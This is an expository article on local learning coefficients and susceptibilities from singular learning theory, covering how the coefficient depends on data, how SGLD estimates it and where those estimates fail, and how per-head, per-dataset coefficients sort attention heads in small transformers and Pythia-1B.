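# Learning coefficients on chosen datasets and susceptibilities: measuring which data shapes which structure in a neural network

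## What a learning coefficient measures, and why the data it is measured on matters

A learning coefficient measures how tightly a loss function constrains the weights of a trained neural network. The weights are the network's adjustable numbers, often millions of them, and training sets them to reduce the loss, a measure of prediction error. Usually many different settings of the weights do equally well. The learning coefficient is lower when the weights have more freedom to vary near the setting that training reached without raising the loss.

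The learning coefficient comes from singular learning theory, which Sumio Watanabe developed for statistical models in which many parameter settings compute the same function. Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023), in *The Local Learning Coefficient*, adapted it to individual trained networks and gave a practical way to estimate it. Since 2024, researchers, many of them at the research organization Timaeus, have computed it on chosen datasets and for single parts of a network. They have also introduced the susceptibility, which measures how a part of the network responds to a small change in the data.

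Part of the interest comes from AI safety. In *You Are What You Eat*, Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) argue that two networks can perform equally well on their training data but compute their outputs in different ways, and so behave differently on inputs outside that data. Ordinary tests can miss this difference, which raises the question of whether a geometric measurement could detect it and, if so, on which data it should be taken.

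### Loss, degeneracy and singular models

Given an input x, a network with weights w assigns a probability p(y | x, w) to each possible output y. (In a language model, x is the text so far and y is the next token, a word or piece of a word.) The loss on one example is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the correct output. Averaging over a data distribution q gives the population loss:

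L(w) = average over (x, y) drawn from q of −log p(y | x, w)

In practice, one averages the loss over n sampled examples and writes the result as L_n(w). The shape of L depends on the distribution q, which is easy to forget because the notation usually omits q.

With d weights, the loss L is a landscape over a d-dimensional space, and training moves the weights toward a low point w*. Degeneracy is the freedom to move the weights away from w* without raising the loss. Classical statistics mostly excludes degeneracy by assuming that models are regular. In a regular model, different parameters always give different predictions, and the Fisher information matrix, which records how fast the predictions change as the parameters move, has no flat directions. A model that fails either condition is singular. Neural networks easily fail these conditions. For example, Levine (2026) points out in *Math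 for AI Safety* that if one column of a weight matrix is zero, the corresponding row of the matrix before it can take any values without affecting the output.

### Measuring degeneracy by volume

To put a number on this, choose a small tolerance ε and ask how large a region of weights around w* has loss within ε of the minimum. Call its volume V(ε). As ε shrinks, so does the volume, and the local learning coefficient (LLC), written λ, is the exponent at which it does so:

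V(ε) ≈ c · ε^λ

Some landscapes add a power of log(1/ε) to the right-hand side, which changes nothing essential here.

For a single weight with loss w², the settings within tolerance ε form an interval of length 2√ε, so λ = 1/2. With two weights and loss u² + v², they form a disc of area πε, so λ = 1. Each further weight that the data constrain quadratically adds 1/2 to λ. A regular model with d parameters therefore has λ = d/2 at every minimum, so λ can't be used to distinguish between its minima.

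*Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* (Ji, Wang and Sun, 2026) uses the loss K(u, v) = (u + v)² as its illustration. This loss is zero wherever v = −u, so the minimum is a whole line. The weights within tolerance are those with |u + v| < √ε, which form a strip along that line. Inside the square where u and v both run from −1 to 1, the strip has width 2√ε in the v direction at almost every u, so its area is about 4√ε. The exponent is therefore 1/2, whereas a regular model with two parameters would have an exponent of 1. Cutting the tolerance from 0.01 to 0.0001 shrinks the disc's area by a factor of 100 but the strip's by a factor of only about 10.

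In *Loss Landscape Degeneracy and Stagewise Development in Transformers*, Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2025) warn against taking literally the common description of a low LLC as a "broad basin". Multiplying K by 100 makes the strip ten times narrower, but its area still scales as √ε, so λ is still 1/2. The change in curvature affects only the constant c. The exponent depends on how the loss grows in each direction. When the loss is a sum of separate terms, a direction with quadratic growth contributes 1/2 to λ, one with quartic growth contributes 1/4, and an unused direction contributes nothing. The usual second-derivative measures of flatness miss part of this because they can't distinguish a quartic direction from an unused one.

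Lau and colleagues also interpret the coefficient in terms of information. Specifying a smaller region takes more bits, and λ is roughly the number of extra bits needed to halve an already small error. Researchers therefore also treat the LLC as a measure of complexity, with simpler solutions having lower values.

### Why a Bayesian learner ends up at low coefficients

Singular learning theory is a theory of Bayesian learning. A Bayesian learner does not settle on one setting of the weights. It starts with a prior distribution over all of them and reweights each setting by the probability that it gave to the data, which produces a posterior distribution. The share of the posterior that lands in a neighborhood of w* depends on that neighborhood's free energy, the negative logarithm of its total weight, and the lower the free energy, the larger the share. Watanabe's formula gives the free energy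 for large n:

F_n ≈ n · L_n(w*) + λ · log n

A rough argument explains the second term. With n examples, the penalty for excess loss is multiplied by n, so settings whose loss exceeds the minimum by much more than 1/n get almost no weight. The remaining settings, whose loss is within about 1/n of the minimum, fill a volume proportional to n^(−λ). The negative logarithm of that volume is λ log n plus a constant.

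When two solutions have the same loss, the loss terms cancel and the posterior favors the solution with the lower LLC. With n examples, an LLC lower by 1 multiplies a solution's posterior odds by about n, so with a million examples the odds are roughly a million to one, up to factors that grow more slowly. When the losses differ, the favored solution depends on the amount of data. Suppose a simple solution has an LLC lower by 10 but a loss higher by 0.001. At 10,000 examples, the complexity term favors the simple solution by about 92 and the loss term favors the more accurate one by only 10, so the simple solution has nearly all the posterior probability. The two terms balance near 117,000 examples, and with more data than that the posterior favors the more accurate solution. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues worry about this trade-off because the simple solution might be one that nobody wanted.

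Real networks instead learn by stochastic gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts a single setting of the weights to reduce the loss on small batches of data, and nobody has proved that it selects among solutions as the posterior does. Wang and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning*, cite some theoretical and empirical support for this correspondence but say it "remains a hypothesis rather than a theorem". Hoogland and colleagues call their use of it an analogy, and Levine lists it as a central open question.

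The gap matters when predicting which solution training will find, since that requires the hypothesis. We can describe the landscape around a solution that training has already found without the hypothesis, because the volume of nearby low-loss weights doesn't depend on how the network got there.

### Changing the data changes the coefficient

Lau and colleagues mention that the exponent depends on the data distribution in a singular model, but not in a regular one. The LLC therefore depends on both the weights and the data distribution, so the same network can have a different LLC on each dataset. *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient* (Wang, Hoogland and colleagues, 2024) makes this dependence explicit by writing the loss as ℓ(w; q), where q is the distribution.

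The two-weight example shows how this happens. Suppose a network takes two numbers and outputs u·x₁ + v·x₂, the correct output is always 0, and every training input is (1, 1). The squared error is then (u + v)², which gives the same low-loss strip as before, and λ = 1/2. If half the inputs are changed to (1, 0), the loss becomes half of (u + v)² plus half of u². Both weights must now be near zero to keep the loss low, and λ rises to 1. If all the inputs are (1, 0), λ returns to 1/2, but the free direction is now v alone, whereas with (1, 1) it was changing u and v by opposite amounts.

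The share of new inputs also affects the coefficient measured at a finite tolerance. If only one training input in a hundred is (1, 0), λ is still 1 in the limit of vanishing tolerance. But the rare input constrains the weights so weakly that at tolerances above roughly 0.01 the region still looks like the strip, and a measurement there would give something close to 1/2. Inputs that are rare in training have little effect on the coefficient at practical tolerances, and absent inputs have none, which is a good reason to compute the coefficient on a dataset made of the inputs one cares about.

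Nothing guarantees that a difference in off-distribution behavior (what a model does on inputs that its training distribution contains rarely or never) shows up in the geometry of the training loss. In the example, the settings (0, 0) and (1, −1) both fit every training input perfectly, but on the new input (1, 0) the first outputs 0 and the second outputs 1. On the training data both lie on the same straight valley and have λ = 1/2, so neither the loss nor its geometry distinguishes them. Moving the measurement to new data does not work without further care, because the LLC is defined only at minima, and on the new input only (0, 0) is a minimum of the loss. The example has only two weights, so it proves little about networks with millions, whose solutions may sit in regions of quite different shape.

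### Two classifiers that agree on everything they were trained on

*Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (Li, Kaufmann and colleagues, 2025) studies a less artificial version of the problem. Li and colleagues trained 270 small transformers to label strings of parentheses true or false. Two rules fit the training set. Equal-Count accepts a string with as many opening as closing parentheses. Nested also requires that, reading from left to right, the closing parentheses never outnumber the opening ones. The training set contains only strings that pass both rules, such as `(())`, or fail both, such as `(((`. Li and colleagues left out every string that passes Equal-Count but fails Nested, such as `)(`.

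Every network reached at least 99 percent accuracy on new strings from the training distribution. On the strings left out of training, most networks fell into two groups, one following Equal-Count and the other Nested. Neither the training loss nor a held-out test from the same distribution reveals this split.

Two networks that give the same answers on every training string can still have different LLCs on those strings, because the coefficient depends on how neighboring weights behave. When the losses are equal, the coefficient also determines the Bayesian odds between the two rules, which Wang and Murfet later used to shift which rule networks learn. But a difference between two coefficients isn't enough to tell which network will accept `)(`. Measuring on the left-out strings reveals the disagreement, but anyone who has those strings can run the network on them, so a geometric measurement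 is useful there only if it shows something the outputs do not.

There is some reason to hope that training data can be enough, because Li and colleagues could usually use a network's internal attention patterns on training-type strings alone to predict which rule it followed.

### Attention heads, induction and a small shared transformer

Much of the evidence on language models comes from one small transformer. A transformer keeps a vector for each token in the text, and every layer reads these vectors and adds to them. Attention heads are among the units that do this. At each position, a head divides its attention among the current and earlier tokens, reads mostly from those that get the most, and adds what it read to the current position's vector.

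An induction pattern is a sequence in which a pair of tokens repeats, such as "the cat … the cat". A network can predict the second "cat" by copying the first, without using any facts about cats. A two-layer transformer can do this with two kinds of attention head, which together form the induction circuit. A previous-token head in the first layer records, at each position, the token that came just before. An induction head in the second layer attends to an earlier position whose recorded token matches the current token, and copies the token at that position.

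The shared transformer has about 3 million parameters and two layers of eight heads each, with no other processing layers between them. Hoogland and colleagues trained it for 50,000 steps on text from the Pile, a large public collection, and estimated the LLC of each saved version by sampling nearby weights. They divided training into five stages at the points where the LLC curve levelled off, then looked for changes in the network that coincided with those stages.

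| Stage | Last step | Change in test loss | Change in estimated LLC | What develops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LM1 | 900 | −2.33 | +26.4 | Prediction from the current token alone (bigrams) |
| LM2 | 6,500 | −1.22 | +22.5 | Common three- and four-token sequences; use of word position |
| LM3 | 8,500 | −0.18 | −1.57 | Previous-token heads |
| LM4 | 17,000 | −0.40 | +8.62 | Induction heads |
| LM5 | 50,000 | −0.34 | +1.77 | No significant change found |

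Four of the five stages coincide with a recognizable change in the model, and other training runs gave similar divisions. This is decent evidence that the coefficient registers the formation of internal structure, but it only shows that the two coincide in time. Hoogland and colleagues leave a causal link to future work. In LM3, the estimated LLC falls while previous-token heads are forming, which the standard picture of a tradeoff between lower loss and higher complexity does not explain.

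Wang and colleagues later sorted the sixteen heads of the same network by what they do. Besides previous-token and induction heads, they found current-token heads, which attend to the token at their own position. They called the rest multigram heads, because removing one tends to damage the prediction of common short sequences, including sequences whose tokens are separated by others. The LLC values in the table cannot show these differences, because each is measured for the whole network on its training text in general.

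## How the coefficient is estimated, and how far the estimates can be trusted

Nobody can compute the LLC of an ordinary neural network directly from its definition, because that would mean measuring the volume of an irregular region in a space with millions of dimensions. Hitchcock and Hoogland (2025) note in *From Global to Local* that the only known exact method is an algebraic procedure that is intractable for most models. Researchers instead estimate the LLC by randomly perturbing the trained weights many times, recording how much the loss rises, and converting the average rise into a coefficient.

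### From volumes to an average loss

The perturbed weights come from the localized posterior, a probability distribution over weights that favors low loss and stays close to the trained weights w*. Lau and colleagues give it the density

p(w) ∝ exp( −nβ · L_n(w) − (γ/2) · ‖w − w*‖² )

Here n is the number of examples, and the inverse temperature β controls how strongly the distribution favors low loss. The localization strength γ acts like the stiffness of a spring pulling the weights back toward w*.

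The average loss under this distribution is informative because of the volume law. Write e for the excess loss above the minimum. The volume of weights with excess below e grows as e^λ, so the volume at an excess close to e is proportional to e^(λ−1). If we ignore the spring, the posterior multiplies this volume by exp(−nβ·e). The excess loss then follows a gamma distribution with mean λ/(nβ), and multiplying that mean by nβ recovers λ. This gives the estimator:

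λ̂ = nβ · ( average of L_n(w) over the localized posterior − L_n(w*) )

Lau and colleagues derive the same formula by solving Watanabe's free-energy formula for λ. The free energy is too hard to compute, but Watanabe showed that the posterior average of n·L_n(w) matches it to leading order when β = 1/log n, so researchers usually choose that value. With a million examples, this makes nβ about 72,000.

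### Drawing the samples

To sample from the localized posterior, Lau and colleagues use stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD), which takes gradient steps with added noise. The procedure runs as follows:

1. Start at the trained weights w*.
2. Take a small random batch of examples, record the loss on it, and compute the gradient of that loss.
3. Change the weights by (η/2) · [γ(w* − w) − nβ · gradient], plus Gaussian noise with variance η in every weight. The number η is the step size.
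4. Repeat steps 2 and 3, often thousands of times, and discard the losses from the early "burn-in" period, before the chain of samples has settled.
5. Average the remaining losses, subtract the loss at w*, and multiply by nβ.

Each repetition takes about as much computation as one ordinary training step, but the total can be large. *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (2025) lists the many passes over the data as a drawback of the method and proposes estimating the local volume from a few samples instead.

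The product nβ sets the scale of loss differences at which the estimator measures the loss landscape, since the typical excess loss is λ/(nβ). It also multiplies any error in the average loss, so at nβ = 72,000 an error of 0.001 moves the estimate by 72.

The localization strength γ has to be large enough to keep the chain near w*, but if it is too large, the pull toward w* outweighs the loss gradient and the samples no longer reflect the loss landscape. *Structure Development in List-Sorting Transformers* (2025) describes the aim as sampling a region wide enough to capture the volume of the minimum but too narrow to include neighboring minima. Lau and colleagues suggest values of γ between 1 and 10 when there are problems with the chains.

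Lau and colleagues consider the step size the most important setting. If it is too small, the chain doesn't spread out enough in the time available and the estimate is too low. A step size that is too large causes numerical errors, which push the estimate up or make the chain diverge. To check for these errors, they compute, at some of the steps, the probability that an exact sampler would have accepted the move, and aim for an average between 0.9 and 0.95. They also inspect the recorded losses, which should rise and then level off. If the losses are still rising at the end, even slowly, the estimate may be much too low.

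### What the estimator returns on a quadratic loss

We can work out the estimate exactly when the loss near w* is quadratic. Let u_i be the displacement in direction i and μ_i the curvature in that direction, so that the excess loss is ½ Σ μ_i·u_i². The localized posterior is then proportional to exp(−½ Σ (nβ·μ_i + γ)·u_i²), which is an independent Gaussian in each direction with variance 1/(nβ·μ_i + γ). Direction i adds half of μ_i times this variance to the average loss. Summing over directions and multiplying by nβ gives

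λ̂ = ½ · Σ nβ·μ_i / (nβ·μ_i + γ)

Ji and colleagues use an equivalent formula and note that its value is half of what David MacKay called the effective number of well-determined parameters in earlier Bayesian work. A direction adds almost ½ to the total when its curvature is far above γ/(nβ), and almost nothing when its curvature is far below.

Take nβ = 100, γ = 1 and three directions with curvatures 1, 0.01 and 0:

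| Curvature | Contribution to the estimate | Contribution to the true coefficient |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.495 | 0.5 |
| 0.01 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 0.745 | 1 |

The estimate misses half of the weakly constrained direction's contribution. Rare inputs cause the same problem. In the earlier two-weight network, the input that made up one percent of the training data produces a direction with a curvature of almost exactly 0.01, so the estimate at these settings would be about 0.75.

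Raising nβ to 10,000 would bring the estimate in the table to 0.995, but ordinarily that takes more data. Lowering γ to 0.1 would bring it to 0.95, but would also let the weights move farther from w*. Only the spring holds them back in the flat direction, so their typical displacement there is 1/√γ, which would grow from 1 to about 3.2. This does no harm if the loss is exactly quadratic, but a real network's loss may look quite different three times farther from w*.

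### Tests on networks with known coefficients

To check the estimator, researchers need networks whose coefficients they can calculate. The most realistic ones available are deep linear networks, which multiply the input by a chain of matrices with no nonlinear steps in between. A single matrix could compute the same function, but in a chain, many different weights give the same output. For example, multiplying one matrix by any invertible matrix and its neighbor by the inverse leaves the output unchanged. In 2024 Miki Aoyagi published a formula for the lowest coefficient among all the solutions of such a network.

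Lau and colleagues generated random deep linear networks with up to 100 million weights and found that their estimates closely followed Aoyagi's values. This held whether they started from the weights that had generated the data or from weights found by gradient descent, as one must in practice. But Hitchcock and Hoogland point out that the comparison isn't exact, because each of Aoyagi's values is the lowest coefficient among all solutions, and the solution being tested may have a higher one.

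Hitchcock and Hoogland built a stricter benchmark by constructing solutions whose own coefficients they could calculate. For "special" solutions, the most degenerate ones, Aoyagi's formula gives the exact value. "Generic" solutions are usually less degenerate and require a newer result by Simon Pepin Lehalleur and Richárd Rimányi. The special solutions came from networks with roughly 100,000 to 100 million weights. The calculation for generic solutions becomes infeasible as networks grow, so the networks used for them had at most about 10,000 weights. They used a million examples in batches of 500, set γ = 1 and β = 1/log n, and ran each chain for 50,000 steps, discarding the first 90 percent.

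One study compared five samplers: plain SGLD, two variants that adapt the step size for each weight (RMSPropSGLD and AdamSGLD), and two that use momentum. Every sampler reached an average error near zero at some step size, but with plain SGLD a significant fraction of chains diverged at those step sizes. The adaptive variants were accurate over a wider range of step sizes and varied less from run to run, although their advantage was less clear in the smallest class of special networks.

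The errors also depended on degeneracy, which the estimator is supposed to measure. In the small networks, plain SGLD was accurate at generic solutions but gave values that were too low at special, more degenerate ones. The adaptive samplers overestimated the coefficient at generic solutions, and Hitchcock and Hoogland have no explanation for this. A sampler whose error changes with degeneracy can rank two solutions correctly and still distort the size of the difference between them. Plain SGLD, for instance, would tend to exaggerate the gap between a very degenerate solution and a less degenerate one.

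These results are encouraging, but the true coefficient was available for choosing the step size. For a language model it is unknown, so researchers have to rely on warning signs. RMSPropSGLD has an advantage here because, above a certain step size, its estimates jump to orders of magnitude more than the theoretical maximum of d/2. Hitchcock and Hoogland also followed single attention heads through the training of a four-layer transformer. RMSPropSGLD gave consistent curves, but plain SGLD did not. With too large a step, plain SGLD could also return plausible but wrong values without any obvious warning sign. The true coefficients of those heads are unknown, so the experiment supports the stability of RMSPropSGLD but not its accuracy.

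Deep linear networks also lack some kinds of degeneracy. Their coefficients always equal half the local codimension of the set of solutions (roughly, half the number of independent constraints on the weights), while in other models the coefficient can be lower. There is no general proof that the samplers work. The usual convergence theorems assume that the gradient doesn't grow too quickly with distance, but the loss of a linear network with N layers is a polynomial of degree 2N, which violates the assumption whenever N is more than 1. Hitchcock and Hoogland call it an open theoretical problem why local sampling succeeds in these networks.

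### How far the samples move in a language model

Ji and colleagues tested whether SGLD samples stay in the neighborhood the theory describes. They used Pythia-1B, an openly released language model with about a billion weights, on the task of predicting the next closing bracket. They first defined a region in which the model's predictions stay essentially the same. Inside it, accuracy changes by at most 2 percentage points, the average loss changes by at most 0.1, and no weight matrix moves by more than half its typical size (the root mean square of its entries). They then ran SGLD on five components and on the full model at four points in training, with two chains for each of the 24 conditions.

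| Settings | Median movement, in typical weight sizes | Chains ending inside the region | Full-model loss after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| No perturbation | 0 | – | 1.38 |
| γ = 100, nβ = 636, η = 10⁻⁵ | 2.96 | 0 of 48 | 0.81 |
| γ = 100, nβ = 636, η = 10⁻⁴ | 6.88 | 0 of 48 | 3.42 |
| nβ = 1.77, very weak localization | 4.76 | 0 of 48 | 10.56 |
| γ = 10⁶, η = 10⁻⁷ | 0.08 | 48 of 48 | 1.41 |

The rows with γ = 100 use the standard settings of a widely used software library for these estimates. Under these settings, the added noise moved the weights by three to seven times their typical size. With η = 10⁻⁵, noise alone displaces each weight by about 0.04 over the 160 steps that Ji and colleagues ran. The gradient of the loss was too weak relative to the noise to prevent this, but it was strong enough to fine-tune the model on the small test batch, which lowered the loss from 1.38 to 0.81.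 A true LLC can't be negative, but the estimator subtracts the starting loss, so with this step size it returned a negative coefficient in at least 21 of the 24 conditions, with a median of −172.

A much stiffer spring kept the samples inside the region but removed most of what the method is meant to measure. Holding the displacement to a twentieth of the typical weight size requires a γ of about 700,000. At that value the loss gradient is negligible, and the samples come from the spring's Gaussian alone. In the closed form, when γ is far above every nβ·μ_i, the estimate reduces to nβ/(2γ) times the sum of the curvatures μ_i, so it measures total curvature instead of the number of constrained directions.

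The change in predictions shows that the samples had left the region around the solution. Large weight movements alone would not show this, since a degenerate network should have directions in which its weights can move freely. The negative estimates may be due in large part to the short chains and the small dataset of 5,475 scored positions, which the model could easily overfit, whereas the benchmark on linear networks used a million examples and 50,000 steps. More data would not remove the movement in unconstrained directions. Given enough steps, that movement settles near 1/√γ per weight, or 0.1 at γ = 100, which is roughly seven times the typical weight size in Pythia-1B. An estimate from a large model should therefore come with a report of how far its samples moved and how much the predictions changed.

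Ji and colleagues avoid the problem by restricting the samples to the region where predictions hold and by computing the curvatures directly, which lets them evaluate the closed form for any choice of nβ and γ. With displacements measured in units of typical weight size, each of two successive tenfold increases in nβ/γ raised the estimate for a component about fourfold, because more of the weakly constrained directions passed the threshold. In theory, the estimate should level off at the true coefficient, but it showed no sign of doing so in the range they examined. An LLC quoted for a part of such a model therefore counts the directions whose curvature exceeds a chosen level, and that level has to be reported with it.

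Ji and colleagues also checked how much the estimate depends on anything beyond curvature. Inside the region, the correction for quartic growth was typically about 0.03 percent of the estimate at the largest nβ/γ where they sampled it. So although the LLC distinguishes a quartic direction from an unused one, this made almost no difference to the estimate at these scales in Pythia-1B.

### Weights that are not at a minimum

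The LLC is defined at a minimum of the loss, but researchers often want to follow it through training, before the weights have reached one. Cai (2026) analyzes the resulting error in *Noise-Debiased Thermodynamic Variance for Local Learning Coefficient Probes*. Suppose the loss is linear near the current weights, with steepness g. The chain drifts downhill until the spring stops it, so the average loss ends up below the starting loss and the estimate is negative, equal to −(nβ)²·g²/γ.

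With nβ = 100 and γ = 1, a slope of 0.01 contributes −1 to the estimate, which cancels the contribution of two fully constrained directions. A slope can also lower the estimate at the end of training if the trained weights are not a minimum of the loss on the dataset used for the measurement.

One remedy is to replace the loss with a measure of how far the perturbed model's predictions diverge from those of the unperturbed model, as Ji and colleagues do. This self-labeled loss is zero at the current weights and can't be negative, so those weights are an exact minimum on any inputs. *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* uses a similar loss to study networks far from a minimum. The estimator then measures how tightly the data constrain the model's current behavior, whether or not that behavior is correct.

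Another remedy is to estimate λ from the variance of the loss. In the gamma distribution above, the variance of the excess loss is λ/(nβ)², so multiplying it by (nβ)² gives λ. Imai proposed an estimator of this kind in 2019. It doesn't need the starting loss, because adding a constant to the loss doesn't change its variance. It doesn't solve the problem of slopes, though. On Cai's plain slope it gives the same number as the usual estimator with the sign reversed, so the error looks like a reasonable positive coefficient.

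The variance method is also less accurate with small batches. Random differences between batches tend to cancel when losses are averaged, but they always increase the variance. Cai's correction evaluates the loss on several fresh batches at each sampled setting of the weights, uses the spread of those losses to estimate the batch noise, and subtracts this estimate from the variance. In five training runs of small networks on handwritten digits, noise made up an estimated 77.5 percent of the uncorrected variance after 40 epochs (passes through the data). Between epochs 40 and 100, the uncorrected measure fell in every run, while the corrected measure rebounded from a mid-training low.

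Noise was enough to reverse the apparent direction of change. The correction adjusts only the recorded losses, so it can't fix the estimate if the chain has sampled the wrong weights. Cai also didn't have the true coefficients for these networks, so we can't say whether the rebound reflects a real change in degeneracy.

### Comparing estimates and following them over time

Because the estimated values depend so much on the settings, researchers usually compare estimates. Lau and colleagues found estimates for an image classifier useful when they varied one factor, such as the training batch size, and kept everything else fixed. Hitchcock and Hoogland tested how reliable such comparisons are by counting how often pairs of estimates were in the same order as the true coefficients. In the larger models, the adaptive samplers preserved the order over a wider range of step sizes than the other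 samplers did, including step sizes too small to give accurate values.

Rankings in Pythia-1B were also stable in some respects. When Ji and colleagues averaged the last 60 samples of each chain instead of all of them, the typical estimate rose by a factor of 1.89, but the ranking of the 144 components hardly changed, with a median correlation of 0.994. In a separate set of 18 components, doubling or halving nβ or the width of the sampled region also hardly changed the order. This second result is weaker evidence of stability, because the estimates at those settings were nearly proportional to nβ/γ, so changing either setting multiplied all of them by about the same factor.

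The estimates can rank solutions in the wrong order when the data constrain some solutions more strongly than others. Suppose network A has two directions of curvature 1 and network B has four of curvature 0.001, so that the true coefficients are 1 and 2. With nβ = 100 and γ = 1, the closed form gives 0.99 for A and 0.18 for B, which wrongly ranks B below A. With nβ = 10,000, it gives 1.00 and 1.82. The same reversal could occur between two datasets if one constrains many directions weakly. A ranking is therefore more convincing if it stays the same when nβ/γ changes by a factor of ten or more.

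LLC curves over the course of training need similar care. In the full Pythia-1B model, the estimates with nβ = 1.77 followed the inverted unperturbed loss, with correlations of about 0.99 on both versions of the bracket task. The samples had moved so far that the perturbed loss was high at almost every point in training, so subtracting the model's own loss from it produced a curve that rose as the model improved. This explains much less of the variation after the first 2,000 steps, and those settings were unusually weak, so the result doesn't show that every published LLC curve just reflects the loss. But a rising curve isn't evidence of new structure until someone has compared it with the loss.

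Short-term drift in the LLC is even harder to interpret. Ji and colleagues found that estimates for single components of Pythia-1B had a median correlation of 0.75 with the growth of one internal feature over the whole of training, but the median correlation between their changes from one checkpoint to the next was only 0.05. On this evidence, drift is too noisy to measure progress on its own. It can still help identify which periods of training to examine, as it did when Hoogland and colleagues divided the small transformer's training into stages.

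## Coefficients for one dataset and one part of a network

An LLC for a whole network can mark a stage of training, but it doesn't show which part of the network changed or what kind of text was involved. Wang and colleagues therefore refined the coefficient by holding all the weights outside one component at their trained values and by replacing the training loss with the loss on a chosen dataset q′. The refined coefficient describes the volume of low-loss settings for one component, such as an attention head, on one dataset, such as computer code.

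### Freezing the rest of the network

Split the trained weights w* into the component's weights c* and the rest r*. Let V(ε) be the volume of settings c near c* for which the loss ℓ(r*, c; q′) is within ε of its value at c*. The refined coefficient is

λ(w*; component, q′) = − limit as ε → 0 of log₂ [ V(ε/2) / V(ε) ]

This is the same exponent as before. If V(ε) = c₀·ε^λ, halving the tolerance multiplies the volume by 2^(−λ), so the formula gives λ. Any extra power of log(1/ε) does not change the limit.

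When q′ is the training distribution, Wang and colleagues call the result the weight-refined LLC. When the component is the whole network and only the dataset changes, they call it the data-refined LLC. Combining the two refinements gives one coefficient for each pairing of a component with a dataset.

The refinements change the SGLD procedure in two ways. Each step, including its noise, moves only the component's weights, and the examples for both the gradient and the recorded loss come from q′. If the steps followed the training loss and only the recorded loss came from q′, the result would instead describe how performance on q′ varies among weight settings that do well on the training data.

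The two-weight network from the first section shows how a weight can be fully constrained on one dataset and free on another. Suppose both weights are 0 after training. On the input (1, 1) the loss is (u + v)². With u fixed at 0 this becomes v², so v has a coefficient of 1/2, and by the same reasoning so does u. On the input (1, 0) the loss is u², so u still has a coefficient of 1/2, but v has a coefficient of 0 because it doesn't affect the loss.

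On (1, 1) the whole network also has a coefficient of 1/2, so the coefficients of the parts add up to twice that of the whole. The sum can also be smaller than the coefficient of the whole. Ji and colleagues give the example of a network with output a + b − ab, where both weights equal 1. Either weight alone is enough to keep the output at 1, so each has a coefficient of 0, but together they have a coefficient of 1/2. Deleting the weights one at a time would also miss their role.

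The definition assumes that c* is a local minimum of the loss on q′, but training gives little reason to expect this when q′ differs from the training data. A slope in the loss at c* lowers the estimate, so a low data-refined value can mean either that the component's weights can change with little effect on the loss or that they are not at a minimum for that dataset.

### Sorting heads by their curves

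Wang and colleagues first computed the weight-refined LLC for each of the sixteen heads in the small two-layer transformer, at many points in training. They used nβ = 30, γ = 200 and a step size of 0.001, with four chains of 200 samples each. In the closed form for a quadratic loss, a direction contributes half its full amount when its curvature is γ/(nβ), which is about 6.7 here. The largest curvature they found in the whole network during training was about 5,000, so the estimate mainly reflects directions with curvatures between about 6.7 and 5,000.

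The curves for different heads started out similar and then separated, and heads of the same type had curves of similar height and shape. Wang and colleagues classified the heads without using the coefficient, relying partly on attention patterns and partly on ablation, which means removing a component's output or replacing it with something uninformative. They replaced each head's output with its average, found the 1,000 tokens in a sample of training text whose predictions worsened most, and sorted those tokens by the kind of pattern they belonged to.

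They then ran four clustering algorithms on the curves. In the second layer, the two induction heads separated clearly from the six multigram heads. Allowing more clusters also separated two of the multigram heads from the rest. One of them mostly closes brackets and quotation marks, and the other completes constructions such as "neither … nor". The multigram heads that memorized more sequences tended to have higher final coefficients, while the heads with lower coefficients tended to follow a simple rule such as copying or closing brackets. This is consistent with interpreting the LLC as a measure of complexity.

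Each layer had only eight curves, too few for the standard scores of cluster quality to work well, so Wang and colleagues chose the number of clusters by eye. One of the finer splits among the multigram heads did not match any obvious difference in what the heads did. Three more networks, trained from different random starting points, provide better evidence. Wang and colleagues sorted the heads of these networks using the clusters from the first. Most heads were assigned to the right group, even though two of the four networks had only one induction head. The exceptions were in the first layer, where the method misclassified a previous-token head as a current-token head in one network and failed to separate the current-token head in another.

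Wang and colleagues say they could not have clustered the heads confidently from the final values alone. This makes the method less useful for a finished network whose earlier checkpoints are unavailable.

### The same heads measured on code

Code is full of repetition, such as variable names that recur and lines with the same syntax, so Wang and colleagues predicted that the induction heads would have higher coefficients on code than on the training text. Multigram heads hold common sequences of ordinary English, many of them rare in code, so their coefficients should be lower there. Measurements on code from GitHub agreed with both predictions. (The paper presents the per-head values only as plots.)

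The two induction heads are named 1:6 and 1:7, for layer and head number, both counted from zero. Their coefficients on the training text were nearly identical at the end of training, but on code 1:6 had a clearly higher coefficient. This suggested a difference in function that nobody had looked for. Both heads complete repeated patterns, but 1:6 might specialize in patterns common in code.

To check this, Wang and colleagues ablated each head and looked at the predictions that got worse. The examples for 1:6 more often involved punctuation and special characters, while those for 1:7 were more like ordinary language. This supports the prediction, although the examples were selected. In the code curves, 1:7 also appeared to develop several thousand steps before 1:6. Wang and colleagues found the same order when they ablated the heads and tracked how much better the network predicts late tokens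 in a text than early ones, an ability that depends on induction.

On code, the coefficients rose for the induction heads and fell for the multigram heads. A steeper loss on code in general would raise every coefficient, so it can't be the whole explanation. The network isn't necessarily at a minimum for code alone, and a slope in the loss lowers the estimate. A slope might therefore account for some of the drop in the multigram heads, but it can't account for the rise in the induction heads.

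The rise is puzzling in theory, though. Suppose code makes up a share p of the training text and the trained weights are at a minimum both for the code and for the rest. The excess loss on the whole text is then at least p times the excess loss on code, so any weights with excess loss of at most ε on the whole text have excess loss of at most ε/p on code. The low-loss region for code is therefore at least as large, up to a rescaling of the tolerance. That rescaling doesn't change the exponent, so in the exact limit a component's coefficient on code should be no greater than its coefficient on the whole text.

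Real estimates can break this rule because they use a finite tolerance, so the strength of a constraint affects the result. A direction that affects only 1 percent of the training text may have a curvature of 1 on that text alone but 0.01 on the full mixture. In the previous section's example, those two curvatures contributed 0.495 and 0.25 to the estimate. Choosing a dataset from within the training text can therefore make existing constraints contribute more to the estimate, but it doesn't add new ones.

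Ji and colleagues show that two datasets give the same exact coefficient if they contain the same inputs and the inputs' relative weights differ between the datasets by no more than a fixed factor. Inputs from outside the training distribution can change the coefficient because they can add new constraints, just as (1, 0) constrained the two-weight network in a way that (1, 1) did not.

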